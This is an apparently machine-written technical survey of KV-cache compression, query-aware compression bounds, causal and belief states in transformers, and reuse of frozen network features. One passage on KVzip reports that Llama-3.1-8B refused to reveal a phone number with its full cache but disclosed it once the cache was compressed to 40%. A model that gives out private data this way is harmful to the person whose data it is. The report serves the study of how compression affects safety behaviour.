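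A model that kept only 1,024 positions could still find one sentence hidden in a text of up to 140,000 tokens, and it lost only a little accuracy from there up to 380,000 tokens. But when Li and colleagues gave the model different instructions about the same document, the important positions changed. They took this as a reason to look at the question before compressing. It also suggests that a context compressed for one question will work less well for a second.

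Kim and colleagues confirmed this on SQuAD, a collection of passages with several questions about each. SnapKV was accurate when Llama-3.1-8B reread and recompressed the passage for every question. Accuracy fell sharply when the model reused the cache made for the first question to answer the others.

### Keeping what reproduces the text

KVzip, a method by Kim and colleagues, is based on the idea that a cache would be adequate for any question about a text if the model could recite the whole text from it. After the prefill, KVzip instructs the model to repeat the text and then feeds it the text itself, in chunks of about 2,000 tokens. One pass over this copy yields all the attention weights, so the model does not have to write the copy itself. Each cache entry's score is the largest weight it receives from any token in this pass, and KVzip deletes the entries with the lowest scores. Taking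 the largest weight instead of the average protects an entry that matters for only one word.

The researchers tested KVzip on 12 benchmarks, most of which ask several questions about each text. With 30% of the cache, Qwen2.5-7B was nearly as accurate as with the full cache on all but one of the retrieval tasks. Older methods, when they also had to compress without the question, did noticeably worse on retrieval even with 90% of the cache.

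However, keeping the cache entries needed to reconstruct the context does not preserve all of the model's behavior. In one example, the text contained a person's phone number. Llama-3.1-8B refused to reveal it when using the full cache but gave the number when using a cache that KVzip had cut to 40% of its original size. The smaller cache kept the entries needed to recite the number but lost whatever had led the model to refuse.

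### Training a cache on practice questions

Eyuboglu and colleagues train a new, smaller cache, which they call a cartridge, instead of selecting entries from the existing one. They start with the keys and values of the text's first p tokens, where p sets the size of the cartridge, and keep the model's parameters fixed. One copy of the model receives a piece of the text, 512 to 4,096 tokens long, and writes a question or request about it, which a second copy answers. Five kinds of generic prompt, such as requests for summaries or creative uses, keep these conversations varied.

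Training then compares two predictions of each next token in the conversation, one from the model with the piece of text in its context and one from the model with only the cartridge. It adjusts the cartridge's keys and values to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The researchers call the whole procedure self-study. On average, cartridges matched the quality of the full cache with 38.6 times less memory, although the saving ranged from about tenfold on one benchmark to a hundredfold on another.

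A simpler version, trained only to predict the text, memorised it almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than the full cache, but did badly on other kinds of question. Almost no information was lost, since the model could recite the text, but it could not use what it had memorised to answer directly. This is also a problem for the idea behind KVzip, because a model that can recite a text may still be unable to answer questions about it.

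The practice conversations effectively define the query class. On LongHealth, a set of questions about medical records, using five kinds of prompt instead of one raised accuracy from 43.6% to 48.4%. Synthetic questions don't always help this much. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) notes that in work on another compression method, Attention Matching, they added little to a prompt that simply repeats the text. Training on them also takes a lot of compute, about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors for one cartridge.

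### The same methods with the question hidden

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings*, measured how much existing methods depend on having the question during compression. They ran each method twice on RULER, a synthetic benchmark that mostly hides facts in long filler text, once with the question in the prompt during compression and once with it added afterwards. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered the questions with between 10% and 75% of the cache. The table gives each method's average lead, in points out of 100, over the best of three crude rules. The best rule was usually to keep the beginning and the most recent tokens.

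| Method | What it scores an entry by | Question visible | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | Attention from the last 64 tokens | +13.2 | −6.6 |
| TOVA | Attention from the last token | +19.8 | +9.5 |
| Expected Attention | Estimated attention from future tokens | −2.7 | −5.1 |
| KeyDiff | How much its key differs from the average key | +18.3 | +17.1 |

When the question is hidden, the last 64 tokens that SnapKV relies on are just the end of the document, which has no special connection to the question. KeyDiff never uses the question, so hiding it makes little difference. However, KeyDiff has an advantage on RULER because the benchmark's repetitive filler makes the hidden facts stand out. On LongBench, a collection of more natural tasks, other methods caught up with KeyDiff. Luo and colleagues did not test KVzip.

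*VarRate* (Esmat, Shah and Jannesari, 2026) tested SnapKV with the question visible and with it hidden, using 20% of the cache. When the question was visible, SnapKV came within 0.2 points of the full cache on LongBench with Llama-3.1-8B, and within 2.5 with Qwen2.5-7B. Hiding the question lowered its score by 13 points with one model and 15 with the other on the three tasks retested. On those tasks, with the question hidden, the full cache averaged 59.1 across both models, KVzip 55.9 and SnapKV 43.6.

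The paper's own method, VarRate, scored 54.0 using the same attention scores as SnapKV, but it stores low-scoring tokens with fewer coordinates instead of deleting them. Much of SnapKV's failure therefore comes from permanently deleting tokens based on a poor guess about which ones will matter.

### Caches cut to a few percent

The best methods that never see the question lose little performance when they keep 20% or 30% of the cache. Operators who store caches for thousands of documents want much smaller ones, since a 5% cache lets them fit 20 times as many in the same memory. Shi compared methods at these smaller sizes on RULER, using texts of about 4,000 tokens and the model Qwen3-8B, which scores 96.5 with the full cache.

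| Method | 3% kept | 5% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| KVzip+ (a refinement of KVzip) | 31.5 | 58.6 | 93.0 |
| KV² | 67.0 | 76.8 | 92.3 |
| Attic-KV | 73.4 | 82.1 | 94.1 |
| Attic-KV with trained restore tokens | 75.7 | 88.9 | 95.2 |

KVzip+ spreads its small budget over the whole text, so an answer's entries are kept hardly more often than any others. KV², from Wesch, Liu and Niehues (2026), picks out tokens with unusual keys and has the model reread only those. Shi's method, Attic-KV, rereads more in passages dense with facts. It also has the model write six likely questions and answer them by quoting the text, then keeps the entries the model uses while rereading these answers. The restore tokens are a small trained addition that helps the model read from a sparse cache.

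Rereading selectively can hurt performance on some tasks when the budget is larger. On LongBench with Llama-3.1-8B, Wesch and colleagues found that KV² beat KVzip by almost 12 points on average with a 5% budget. With a 10% budget, KV² led by only two points, and KVzip did better on all three tasks that ask about a single document.

Shi also tested whether 5% of the cache can hold an answer. When the model rehearsed the actual question and its correct answer, the resulting cache scored 93.5, against 94.7 for the full cache on the same data. Rehearsing the question alone gave 47.0. The model attends to what the question names while reading it, and attends to the answer's entries only while producing the answer. Seeing the question therefore helps less than one might expect if the method uses only the model's attention during reading.

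That experiment made a separate cache for each question, so it does not show that a 5% cache can hold the answers to many questions at once. LooGLE, a set of long documents, is a harder test because one cache per document had to serve about 19 questions on average, each depending on a short passage. Answers from the full cache scored 65.7 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. At 5%, KVzip+ scored 28.1, Attic-KV 36.2, and Attic-KV with restore tokens 40.9, which is still more than a third below the full cache.

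*End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* warns that researchers often evaluate a method by hiding entries in a full cache or by deleting different numbers of entries in different heads, so the memory saved in practice can be smaller than the reported percentage suggests.

### When to wait for the question

SnapKV is the better choice for a document that someone will ask about only once. Esmat and colleagues found that it added 2% to the time of a prefill, while KVzip added 372%. But if the full cache is gone, SnapKV needs a new prefill for every question. Four questions then take about as long as 4.1 prefills, compared with 4.7 for compressing once with KVzip, and from the fifth question on, KVzip takes less time in total.

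*EchoPress* (Lin, Geng and Bourgeat, 2026) has the model reread only the first chunk. It estimates the remaining scores from the query and key vectors of the original prefill, after shifting their positions to where a second copy of the text would be. For 128,000 tokens, this cut the extra time from 77 seconds to 3.9, on top of a prefill of about 34 seconds, so compressing once becomes faster from the second question onwards. EchoPress scored 92.1 on RULER with an eighth of the cache, against 92.2 for KVzip.

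An operator with enough memory can also keep the full cache and wait for the question before choosing which entries to read. In *RefineKV*, Lian, Zhai and Liu (2026) found that, on average, 17.6% of the entries were enough to reproduce the attention output for one query vector to within about 10%. But the entries chosen for different query vectors together made up 96.4% of the cache, so no small fixed set could include all of them. A good answer may still need less of the cache than that, since losing an entry that few query vectors use may do little harm.

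RefineKV divides the cache into clusters of neighbouring tokens and stores an average key and value for each. For every new query vector, it calculates a bound on the error from using each cluster's averages. The bound is large when a cluster receives much attention and its tokens differ in ways that affect the result for that query vector. RefineKV reads the original entries of clusters with large bounds and uses the averages for the others. This made decoding up to 1.66 times faster, but it saves no memory because RefineKV keeps every entry.

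### When part of the question is known

Sometimes only partial information about the question is available before compression. For example, the law firm might say that it will ask about deadlines. Shi tested TaskPress, which receives a written description of the task before compressing the context to 5%. On LongBench it scored 37.1, compared with 28.6 for KVzip+ and 40.6 for Attic-KV. On RULER it scored only 34.0, although a single description had to cover 13 tasks.

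These scores depend on how well a particular method uses the hint. Katende's theorem gives the least that any method would have to store, for tasks that are linear functions of a vector x. A hint with K possible values sorts the tasks into at most K groups, and the encoder learns only which group the task is in. For a group C, let T_C be the matrix that stacks all of its tasks. The smallest number of coordinates that allows every task to be answered exactly is

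p\*(K) = min over groupings of max over groups C of rank(T_C).

The rank is the number of independent quantities that the tasks in a group ask for. To see that this many coordinates are enough, write T_C as a product D·E, where E has as many rows as the rank. The encoder stores Ex, and once the task is known, the decoder applies the matching rows of D. Fewer are not enough, because a summary that serves every task in the group also determines T_C x, and no continuous encoder and decoder can recover that from fewer coordinates than its rank. (As with sufficient statistics, continuity rules out interleaving the digits of many numbers.)

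For example, let x contain four numbers, a, b, c and d, and let the eight possible tasks be to compute a, b, a + b, a − b, c, d, c + d and c − d. Without advance notice of the task, the encoder must keep all four numbers. One bit of notice reduces this to two if it indicates whether the task involves a and b or c and d. A bit that indicates only whether the task involves a single number or a combination doesn't reduce it, because each group of tasks still requires all four numbers. Adding a second bit can't reduce the requirement below two, because however the tasks are grouped, some group still contains two independent tasks. Three bits are enough to identify the task, so the encoder needs to keep only one number.

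Katende applies the theorem to an artificial case of attention over 4,096 tokens, each with a value vector of 128 numbers. The keys and queries are chosen so that each output is half the token's own value vector plus half the average of all the value vectors. The outputs form 512 blocks of eight, and the continuation of the text will need one block. If that block isn't specified before encoding, the encoder must keep 524,288 coordinates, as many as the original values contain. Specifying it takes nine bits and reduces the number of coordinates needed to 1,024.

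Knowing the task in advance does not always save so much, because some tasks share information that the encoder must keep whichever one is chosen. Suppose an engineer simulates a structure with 64 regions and will later examine one of them. Examining any region requires the same 256 coordinates for the boundaries between regions, plus 128 for that region alone. Even when the engineer names the region in advance, the encoder must keep 256 + 128 = 384 coordinates.

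A third example has eight families of 16 tasks. Each task needs 64 coordinates shared by all tasks, 256 shared within its family and eight of its own.

| Bits of notice | Attention outputs | Regions of a structure | Families of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 524,288 | 8,448 | 3,136 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 1,280 | 448 |
| 6 | 8,192 | 384 | 336 |
| 9 | 1,024 | 384 | 328 |

For the families, using three bits to identify the family gives almost all of the saving. Finding the best grouping is NP-hard in general, so a designer may have to accept a good but suboptimal one.

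The theorem does not determine how far a deployed model's cache can be compressed. It covers a finite list of linear tasks and exact answers, whereas a real attention output depends on a query vector unavailable to the encoder, and an answer can be useful despite some error. The theorem's coordinates also can't be compared directly with the bits in the bounds based on the dual VC dimension.

Katende extends the theorem to approximate answers and tests this version on linear classifiers that score each image for ten classes. With one bit of advance information about which score would be requested, exact answers needed five coordinates and approximate answers needed four. The average errors in the scores were small on all three image collections, but the accuracy of choosing the highest-scoring class fell by 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 2.6 on SVHN and 11 on Fashion-MNIST, because a small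 error can change which of two close scores is higher.

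## Summaries that predict a whole future

Katende's theorem covers a finite list of tasks, but someone watching a process such as the weather or a stream of text may want to answer any of an unlimited number of questions about what happens next. They can still use a single relevance variable, the entire future. A summary of the past that is sufficient for the entire future answers any question about it as well as the full past would, and for some processes this summary takes less than one bit.

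### Causal states

Two pasts belong to the same causal state if every possible future has the same probability after both. The summary records only which causal state the past belongs to. *What Is a Macrostate?* dates the idea to work by Crutchfield and Young in 1989, and *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes how it grew out of methods for detecting chaos in turbulent fluids.

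Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that the causal state is minimal sufficient for the future, meaning it is the smallest summary that predicts the future as well as the full past does. The proof is like the one for the coarsest state sufficient for a task family. Any summary that predicts equally well can merge two pasts only if they have the same forecast. If the designer chose the whole future as Y, the information bottleneck would therefore store the causal state in the limit of large β.

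The past affects the answer to any question about the future only through the causal state, whether the question is about the next symbol, the time until some event or an average over the next thousand steps. *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks* points out that the same is true of decisions under any loss function.

### A sequence that needs less than one bit

Suppose a process produces a random sequence of 0s and 1s. After a 1, the next symbol is always 0. After a 0, it is equally likely to be either. Only the last symbol affects what comes next, so there are two causal states, "after a 0" and "after a 1". Let p be the long-run share of 1s. Every 1 comes after a 0, and half of the 0s lead to a 1, so p = (1 − p)/2, which gives p = 1/3. The entropy of the causal state is

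(2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 ≈ 0.92 bits.

This quantity is the statistical complexity of the process, which *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes as the least information needed to reproduce it.

These 0.92 bits are enough to answer any question about the future as well as the whole past would. For example, the probability that the next three symbols contain exactly one 1 is 62.5% after a 0 and 75% after a 1. Knowing a million earlier symbols would not improve either forecast.

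The state holds only 0.25 bits of information about the future, because knowing the last symbol lowers the uncertainty about the next one from 0.92 to 0.67 bits. It provides no further information about later symbols. Even so, a better code could not remove the other 0.67 bits of storage, because every sufficient summary determines the state.

The same summary does not determine how many 1s have appeared so far. The sequences 0000000000 and 1010101010 both end in 0, so they belong to the same causal state, but the first contains no 1s and the second contains five. After 1,000 symbols, the count has about 5.2 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the causal state removes almost none of it.

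The count would help predict the future if the probability of a 1 after a 0 were constant but unknown to the observer. The past would then be evidence about that probability, as it was for the coin of unknown bias, and a summary would have to keep the relevant counts to predict as well as the full past does. The contents of a causal state therefore depend on what the observer already knows about the process.

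### Belief states and predictive-state representations

In many processes, the symbols do not directly reveal the state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a new random bit each time. The process has three hidden states, one for when the 0 comes next, one for the 1 and one for the random bit. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point cannot see the hidden state but can keep a probability for each one, and this list of probabilities is called a belief state.

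Bayes' rule updates the belief after each symbol. Let η be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i produces symbol x and moves to state j. After symbol x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

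The belief state is sufficient for predicting the whole future, because the future depends on the past only through the hidden state. But the belief state may not be minimal. If two hidden states give the same probabilities for every future, how a belief state divides probability between them doesn't affect any forecast, so belief states that differ only in that division correspond to the same causal state.

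Many sets of hidden states can generate the same sequence, so two observers can predict equally well with different belief states. A predictive-state representation avoids this by storing the probabilities of a few observable future events, from which the probability of any other future event can be calculated. In the repeating process, two probabilities are enough: that the next symbol is 1, and that the symbol after it is 1.

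| Symbols seen so far | Belief that the 0, the 1 or the random bit is next | Next symbol is 1 | Symbol after next is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 0% |

### From the next symbol to the whole future

All three rows of the table have the same forecast for the next symbol, so a summary made only to predict that symbol could merge them. But the merged summary would fail to predict the symbol after it. If the next symbol is 0, the sequence 1, 0, 0 must continue with a 1, while 0, 1, 0 must continue with a 0.

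According to *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026), a summary that is sufficient to predict the next k symbols may not be enough to predict the next k after another symbol arrives, because the new window includes a symbol that the old one did not. Increasing k does not always solve this problem. The smallest refinement that an observer can always update is the summary that predicts the full future.

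This suggests a second route to that summary. Call a summary updatable if the old summary and the new symbol together determine the new summary. As Shalizi explains in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, an updatable summary that predicts the next symbol as well as the full past does is sufficient for the whole future. If s₀ is the current summary and each new symbol xₜ turns sₜ₋₁ into sₜ, then

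p(x₁, x₂, x₃, … | past) = p(x₁|s₀) · p(x₂|s₁) · p(x₃|s₂) · …

The current summary s₀ and x₁ determine s₁, then s₁ and x₂ determine s₂, and so on. An observer can therefore calculate the whole right-hand side from s₀ without knowing the past.

A recurrent neural network reads one symbol at a time and carries forward only its internal state. To predict the next symbol as well as possible at every step, it has to keep everything that helps predict the whole future, even though its training rewards only the next symbol. (Other theorems derive belief-like memory from the ability to achieve many goals.) The argument for recurrent networks doesn't apply to transformers, which can look back at every earlier token through the key-value cache. A transformer could ignore a distinction at one position and work it out later. Shai and colleagues therefore treated belief states in transformers as a hypothesis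 to test.

### Looking for belief states in transformers

They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are processes with hidden states like the repeating one above. Each layer of a transformer reads and adds to a running vector called the residual stream, and they fitted a linear map from this vector to the correct belief state. One process, Mess3, has only three hidden states, but its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional residual stream closely reproduced this fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone had not produced the fractal.

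Mess3 cannot be used to test whether a network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next symbol, because the next-symbol probabilities in Mess3 determine the belief state. A second process repeatedly produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ. It allows this test because many of its 36 belief states share the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, compared with 31% for distances between next-symbol probabilities.

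The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for later predictions. But the researchers could recover the full set of belief states only by combining the activations of all layers. The final layer did not contain them all, presumably because it only has to support the next prediction. Using that layer as a general summary of the past would lose information that other layers hold. A hand-built transformer solves the same task without the linear form, so that form isn't inevitable. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how attention makes a transformer's updates depart from Bayes' rule.

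A belief about several interacting things can require a lot of storage. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies sequences produced by two agents that respond to each other's actions. If the agents' hidden states are independent at the start, an observer can keep a separate belief about each agent without losing information. When each agent has three hidden states and the second can take three actions, the paper's formulas give 26 numbers for one joint belief and ten for two separate beliefs. In the paper's trained transformers, linear probes recovered the separate beliefs with an R² (the share of variance explained) of at least 0.992.

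Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence. This moved the predictions about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, although the swap worked less well for some other processes. They also found that merging symbols in the data can destroy the separation between the agents, so a less detailed record can require a larger summary.

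These networks were trained only on the process they had to predict. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six ordinary language models with up to nine billion parameters. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models, and the language model had to infer the process from the letters. The researchers had designed 30 of the processes themselves, so these were unlikely to have been in the language models' training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the probes did better than the correct next-letter probabilities could explain.

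When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief at the last ten positions, the language models' forecasts followed the new belief. But part of every belief is the next-letter forecast itself, and the researchers do not know whether the rest affects later predictions. They also chose processes with low entropy and distinctive belief states.

With ordinary text, nobody knows the correct hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search of a pretrained language model for groups of features arranged like belief states. Only one group had support for this interpretation from both prediction and intervention.

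### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

A network can contain enough information to answer a new question and still fail to answer it, even after a little training on it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the simulated orbits of planets in ten million solar systems. Each sequence listed positions at regular intervals, with every coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins. The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 for solar systems outside the training data.

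Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network, training it further to output this force. They first gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

Next they fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and ran symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, on its predictions for other systems. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled Newton's law. The same search found the correct law all five times when it used predictions from a simple nearest-neighbour predictor that had the true positions, velocities and masses.

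In a broader test that did not depend on force, the researchers made 100 small data sets whose labels were linear functions of the true positions, velocities and masses, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often made similar predictions for very different physical states and different predictions for similar states.

The network had the necessary information, because its input included every position and a planet's acceleration can be calculated from three successive positions, up to rounding. But it failed to generalise from a few examples in a way consistent with Newton's law.

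A perfect summary of a light planet's path could omit the planet's mass, which hardly affects the path but does affect the force. However, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces in our solar system so that the largest in each orbit was one, which removes the effect of the masses. For the simulated systems, they included two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search returned another wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

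Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. In another test, they fine-tuned networks on arbitrary labels for boards and measured how well the networks separated different boards, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The transformer scored 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. Grouping boards by their legal moves resembles a summary made to predict one step, since two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different moves later.

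Even so, learning to predict moves helped with new questions about the board. After this training, the Othello transformer could learn to identify which colour held more squares with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained on that question from scratch. Shai and colleagues also note that other researchers had found the board state in the residual streams of Othello networks. A probe can therefore find information that a network does not learn to use when fine-tuned on a small sample.

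*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit result to choices in the network's design. When each bin is a separate token, the network has to learn from data which bins are next to each other. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered a coordinate from its token's vector with an R² of only 0.86, which makes distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training so that the network would learn to tolerate its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network received as input.

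| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue it. Its predictions were more accurate than those of the network given only two positions, because the longer record averages out noise.

A planet's position and velocity completely summarise its orbit in these simulations, and so do its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel. Because the suns all have the same mass, each description determines the other, and both determine the force. Minimal sufficiency fixes a summary only up to relabelling, so it cannot explain why force is easy to read from one network and the ellipse is easy to read from another.

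Liu and colleagues used linear probes and simpler data with a single time interval. Their results show that a transformer can represent force almost perfectly, but they don't show that it would pass the fine-tuning tests of Vafa and colleagues.

### Turning every task into one

A model that forecasts the future can answer many questions without fine-tuning. Some hospital models take a patient's records, simulate many possible continuations and count how many include an event such as readmission within 30 days. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (McDermott, Pollet and colleagues, 2026) describes this as reducing every task to one universal task, in this case forecasting the records.

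They write the model's answer to task t about data x as

P(x,t) = D(f(E(x, r_E)), r_D).

The encoder E prepares an input for the universal task, f solves that task, and the decoder D converts the solution into an answer. The encoder also receives a task description r_E, and the decoder receives r_D. With a chatbot, the question enters through the encoder as part of the prompt, while in the hospital model it enters only through the decoder.

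Any model that accepts a task along with the data fits this scheme, but only because one can call the whole model f and let the other parts do nothing. The scheme is more useful for finding the source of an error. McDermott and colleagues compare the model with the best possible predictor for each task and split the difference into several terms:

| Term | What causes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
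| Representation error | The description leaves the task ambiguous | "Predict readmission", without saying whether within 7 or 30 days |
| Universal-task deficiency | A perfect solution to the universal task omits something the answer depends on | "How many 1s so far?", answered from a forecast of the future |
| Labelling error | The rule for reading an answer from an outcome is wrong | Counting day 31 as within 30 days |
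| Decoder error | The decoder only approximates the rule's result | Simulating too few futures |
| Excess and interaction terms | f is imperfect, and its errors combine with those of the other parts | A biased forecast that happens to offset a bad rule |

The representation error sets a minimum for the total, but the middle three terms do not, because the excess and interaction terms can be negative.

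A simpler guarantee holds if the outcome of the universal task determines every answer, the decoder is exact, and both tasks use log loss. The total error is then at most the representation error plus f's error on the universal task. This follows from the data processing inequality, because converting two forecasts of the outcome into forecasts of an answer cannot make them differ more.

The guarantee weakens as questions reach further ahead. Suppose a network's next-symbol forecasts have an average extra log loss of 0.01 bits. These losses add up, so its forecast of the next 100 symbols has an extra loss of one bit. For a yes-or-no question about those 100 symbols, the theorem then guarantees an extra loss of at most one bit, which a constant forecast of 50% would also achieve. The network may do much better, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

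McDermott and colleagues compare forecasting with training a model directly on a family of tasks, each given to the model as part of its input. EveryQuery, a model for hospital records, works this way. It answers in one step, so it has no decoder error, and it does not have to learn details that no task in the family needs. A forecasting model is slower, but it can answer any question whose answer follows from the simulated records, even if its designers never considered that question. It can also answer conditional questions, such as how likely a readmission is if the patient develops an infection, by discarding the simulated futures without an infection. The directly trained model can answer that question only if its designers included such conditions in its tasks.

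## What trained networks keep for tasks they were not trained on

A network trained on one task (the source task) may still help with others. The usual way to reuse it is to remove its last layer, freeze the rest (the encoder), and train a small predictor for the new task on the encoder's output. That output is a summary made for the source task, and the new task is a query that the designers may not have anticipated. Whether reuse works therefore depends on what training does to information that the source task does not need.

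### Whether training compresses the input

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, suggested that training discards information about the input that isn't needed to predict the label. They reported two phases, which *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) summarises. In a short fitting phase, a layer's activations T gain information about both the input X and the label Y. In a longer compression phase, I(X;T) gradually falls while I(T;Y) stays roughly constant. If every network did this, a frozen encoder would work poorly for other tasks.

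Saxe and colleagues (2018) found a compression phase in networks with tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, but not in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. The ReLU networks still generalised well, as *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) points out, so compression cannot be necessary for good performance on new data.

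Part of the trouble was how researchers measured I(X;T). A network without noise is a fixed function of its input. If it gives every input in a finite data set a different output, I(X;T) equals the entropy of the data set throughout training. For continuous inputs, I(X;T) is usually infinite. Researchers sorted the activations into bins to get a finite value that could change during training. Binning has much the same effect as adding noise.

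Suppose x is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a unit outputs tanh(wx). With w = 0.3, the outputs are 0.29, 0.54, 0.72 and 0.83. They fall into four different bins of width 0.1, so the binned output holds two bits about x. With w = 3, all four outputs lie between 0.99 and 1 and share a bin, so the binned output holds no information about x. But the outputs still differ, and a precise enough decoder could recover x from them. A ReLU unit with w = 3 outputs 3, 6, 9 and 12, which fall in separate bins.

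Later studies found compression in some networks and not in others. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Gabrié and colleagues (2019) observed it even with ReLU units when the input contained both relevant and irrelevant information, and that another group found both the fitting and compression phases in VGG16, an image classifier. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that a seven-billion-parameter language model closely followed the two phases during pretraining, while smaller models completed the fitting phase but never approached optimal compression.

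So the two phases do occur, but they are not a general law of training. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that in a network without noise, such measurements track how tightly the activations cluster. Clustering can make an encoder harder to reuse, because a simple predictor may not be able to use small differences within a cluster, but it doesn't show that the information is gone. A more direct test is to try the frozen encoder on a new task.

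### Higher source accuracy and worse transfer

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared the standard log loss with many proposed improvements in networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Many of these alternatives raised ImageNet accuracy, but the frozen features worked substantially worse on other tasks.

The researchers traced this to class separation, or how tightly images of the same class cluster compared with the spread of all images. Features with greater separation gave higher accuracy on ImageNet but were less useful for other tasks. If a network maps all photographs of one class to nearly the same point, a later predictor has little information to tell them apart.

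However, networks trained with different losses differed only in their last few layers, and the choice of loss hardly mattered when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on the new task. As with the transformers of Shai and colleagues, measuring only the final layer can underestimate how much a network has kept.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, study a more extreme case, in which all the training images come from one domain, such as X-rays. Detecting that an image is an X-ray does not help a classifier trained only on X-rays predict the label. Yang and colleagues prove a result like Armstrong's. If the domain features are independent of the features that predict the label, an encoder that is sufficient for the label and minimises the bottleneck functional holds no information about the domain.

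The unforeseen query here is whether an image comes from the same kind of data the network was trained on. The researchers set each detector to accept 95% of images of that kind and then measured how many other images it also accepted.

| Features used by the detector | Images from other domains accepted | New classes from the same domain accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on one domain | 38.9% | 61.8% |
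| DINOv2, pretrained on varied images and not fine-tuned | 0.9% | 79.7% |

The two networks differ in design and pretraining, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole contrast. Still, each set of features is better at a different task, so the researchers' system uses both. It first rejects images from other domains using the pretrained features, then looks for new classes using the fine-tuned features.

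The collapse was far from complete. The fine-tuned network accepted 38.9% of the foreign images, whereas a detector with no information would accept 95%. Ordinary training does not minimise the bottleneck functional, so the theorem does not strictly apply to this network. The theorem also concerns mutual information over the training distribution, which gives no weight to images that never occur in training, so an encoder could satisfy it and still map handwritten digits far from every X-ray.

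### Equal source accuracy and different reuse

In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, source accuracy and transfer moved in opposite directions. Meng and colleagues held source performance almost fixed to see how much reuse could still vary. They trained encoders in pairs. One encoder learned only the source task, while the other also had to make a chosen variable, the candidate state, predictable from its output. The candidate state contained the distinctions that a family of anticipated tasks would need. (It could be finer than the coarsest sufficient state for that family.)

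The researchers then froze the encoders and trained new predictors with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled examples per state. They call the average accuracy across these five training-set sizes low-shot reuse. For nine pairs of encoders trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, source performance differed by an average of 0.0036 on a scale from 0 to 1, but low-shot reuse was 0.1718 higher for the encoders that had learned to preserve the state. When the source task was ordinary classification, the two kinds of encoder had source accuracies of 0.7535 and 0.7602, and their low-shot reuse differed by 0.0768.

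In a more controlled experiment on the source of such a gap, the candidate state had three values: match, mismatch and unknown. Each later task applied a rule to two of these states, such as "is at least one a match?" or "are both the same?", and the test used a combination of states that the predictor had not seen in training. Preserving the state improved performance on later tasks by 0.1715 when few labels were available. With all the available labels, the gain was only 0.0241, and its confidence interval included zero. The encoder trained on the source task alone therefore seems to have kept most of the information these tasks needed, but predictors needed more labelled examples to use it.

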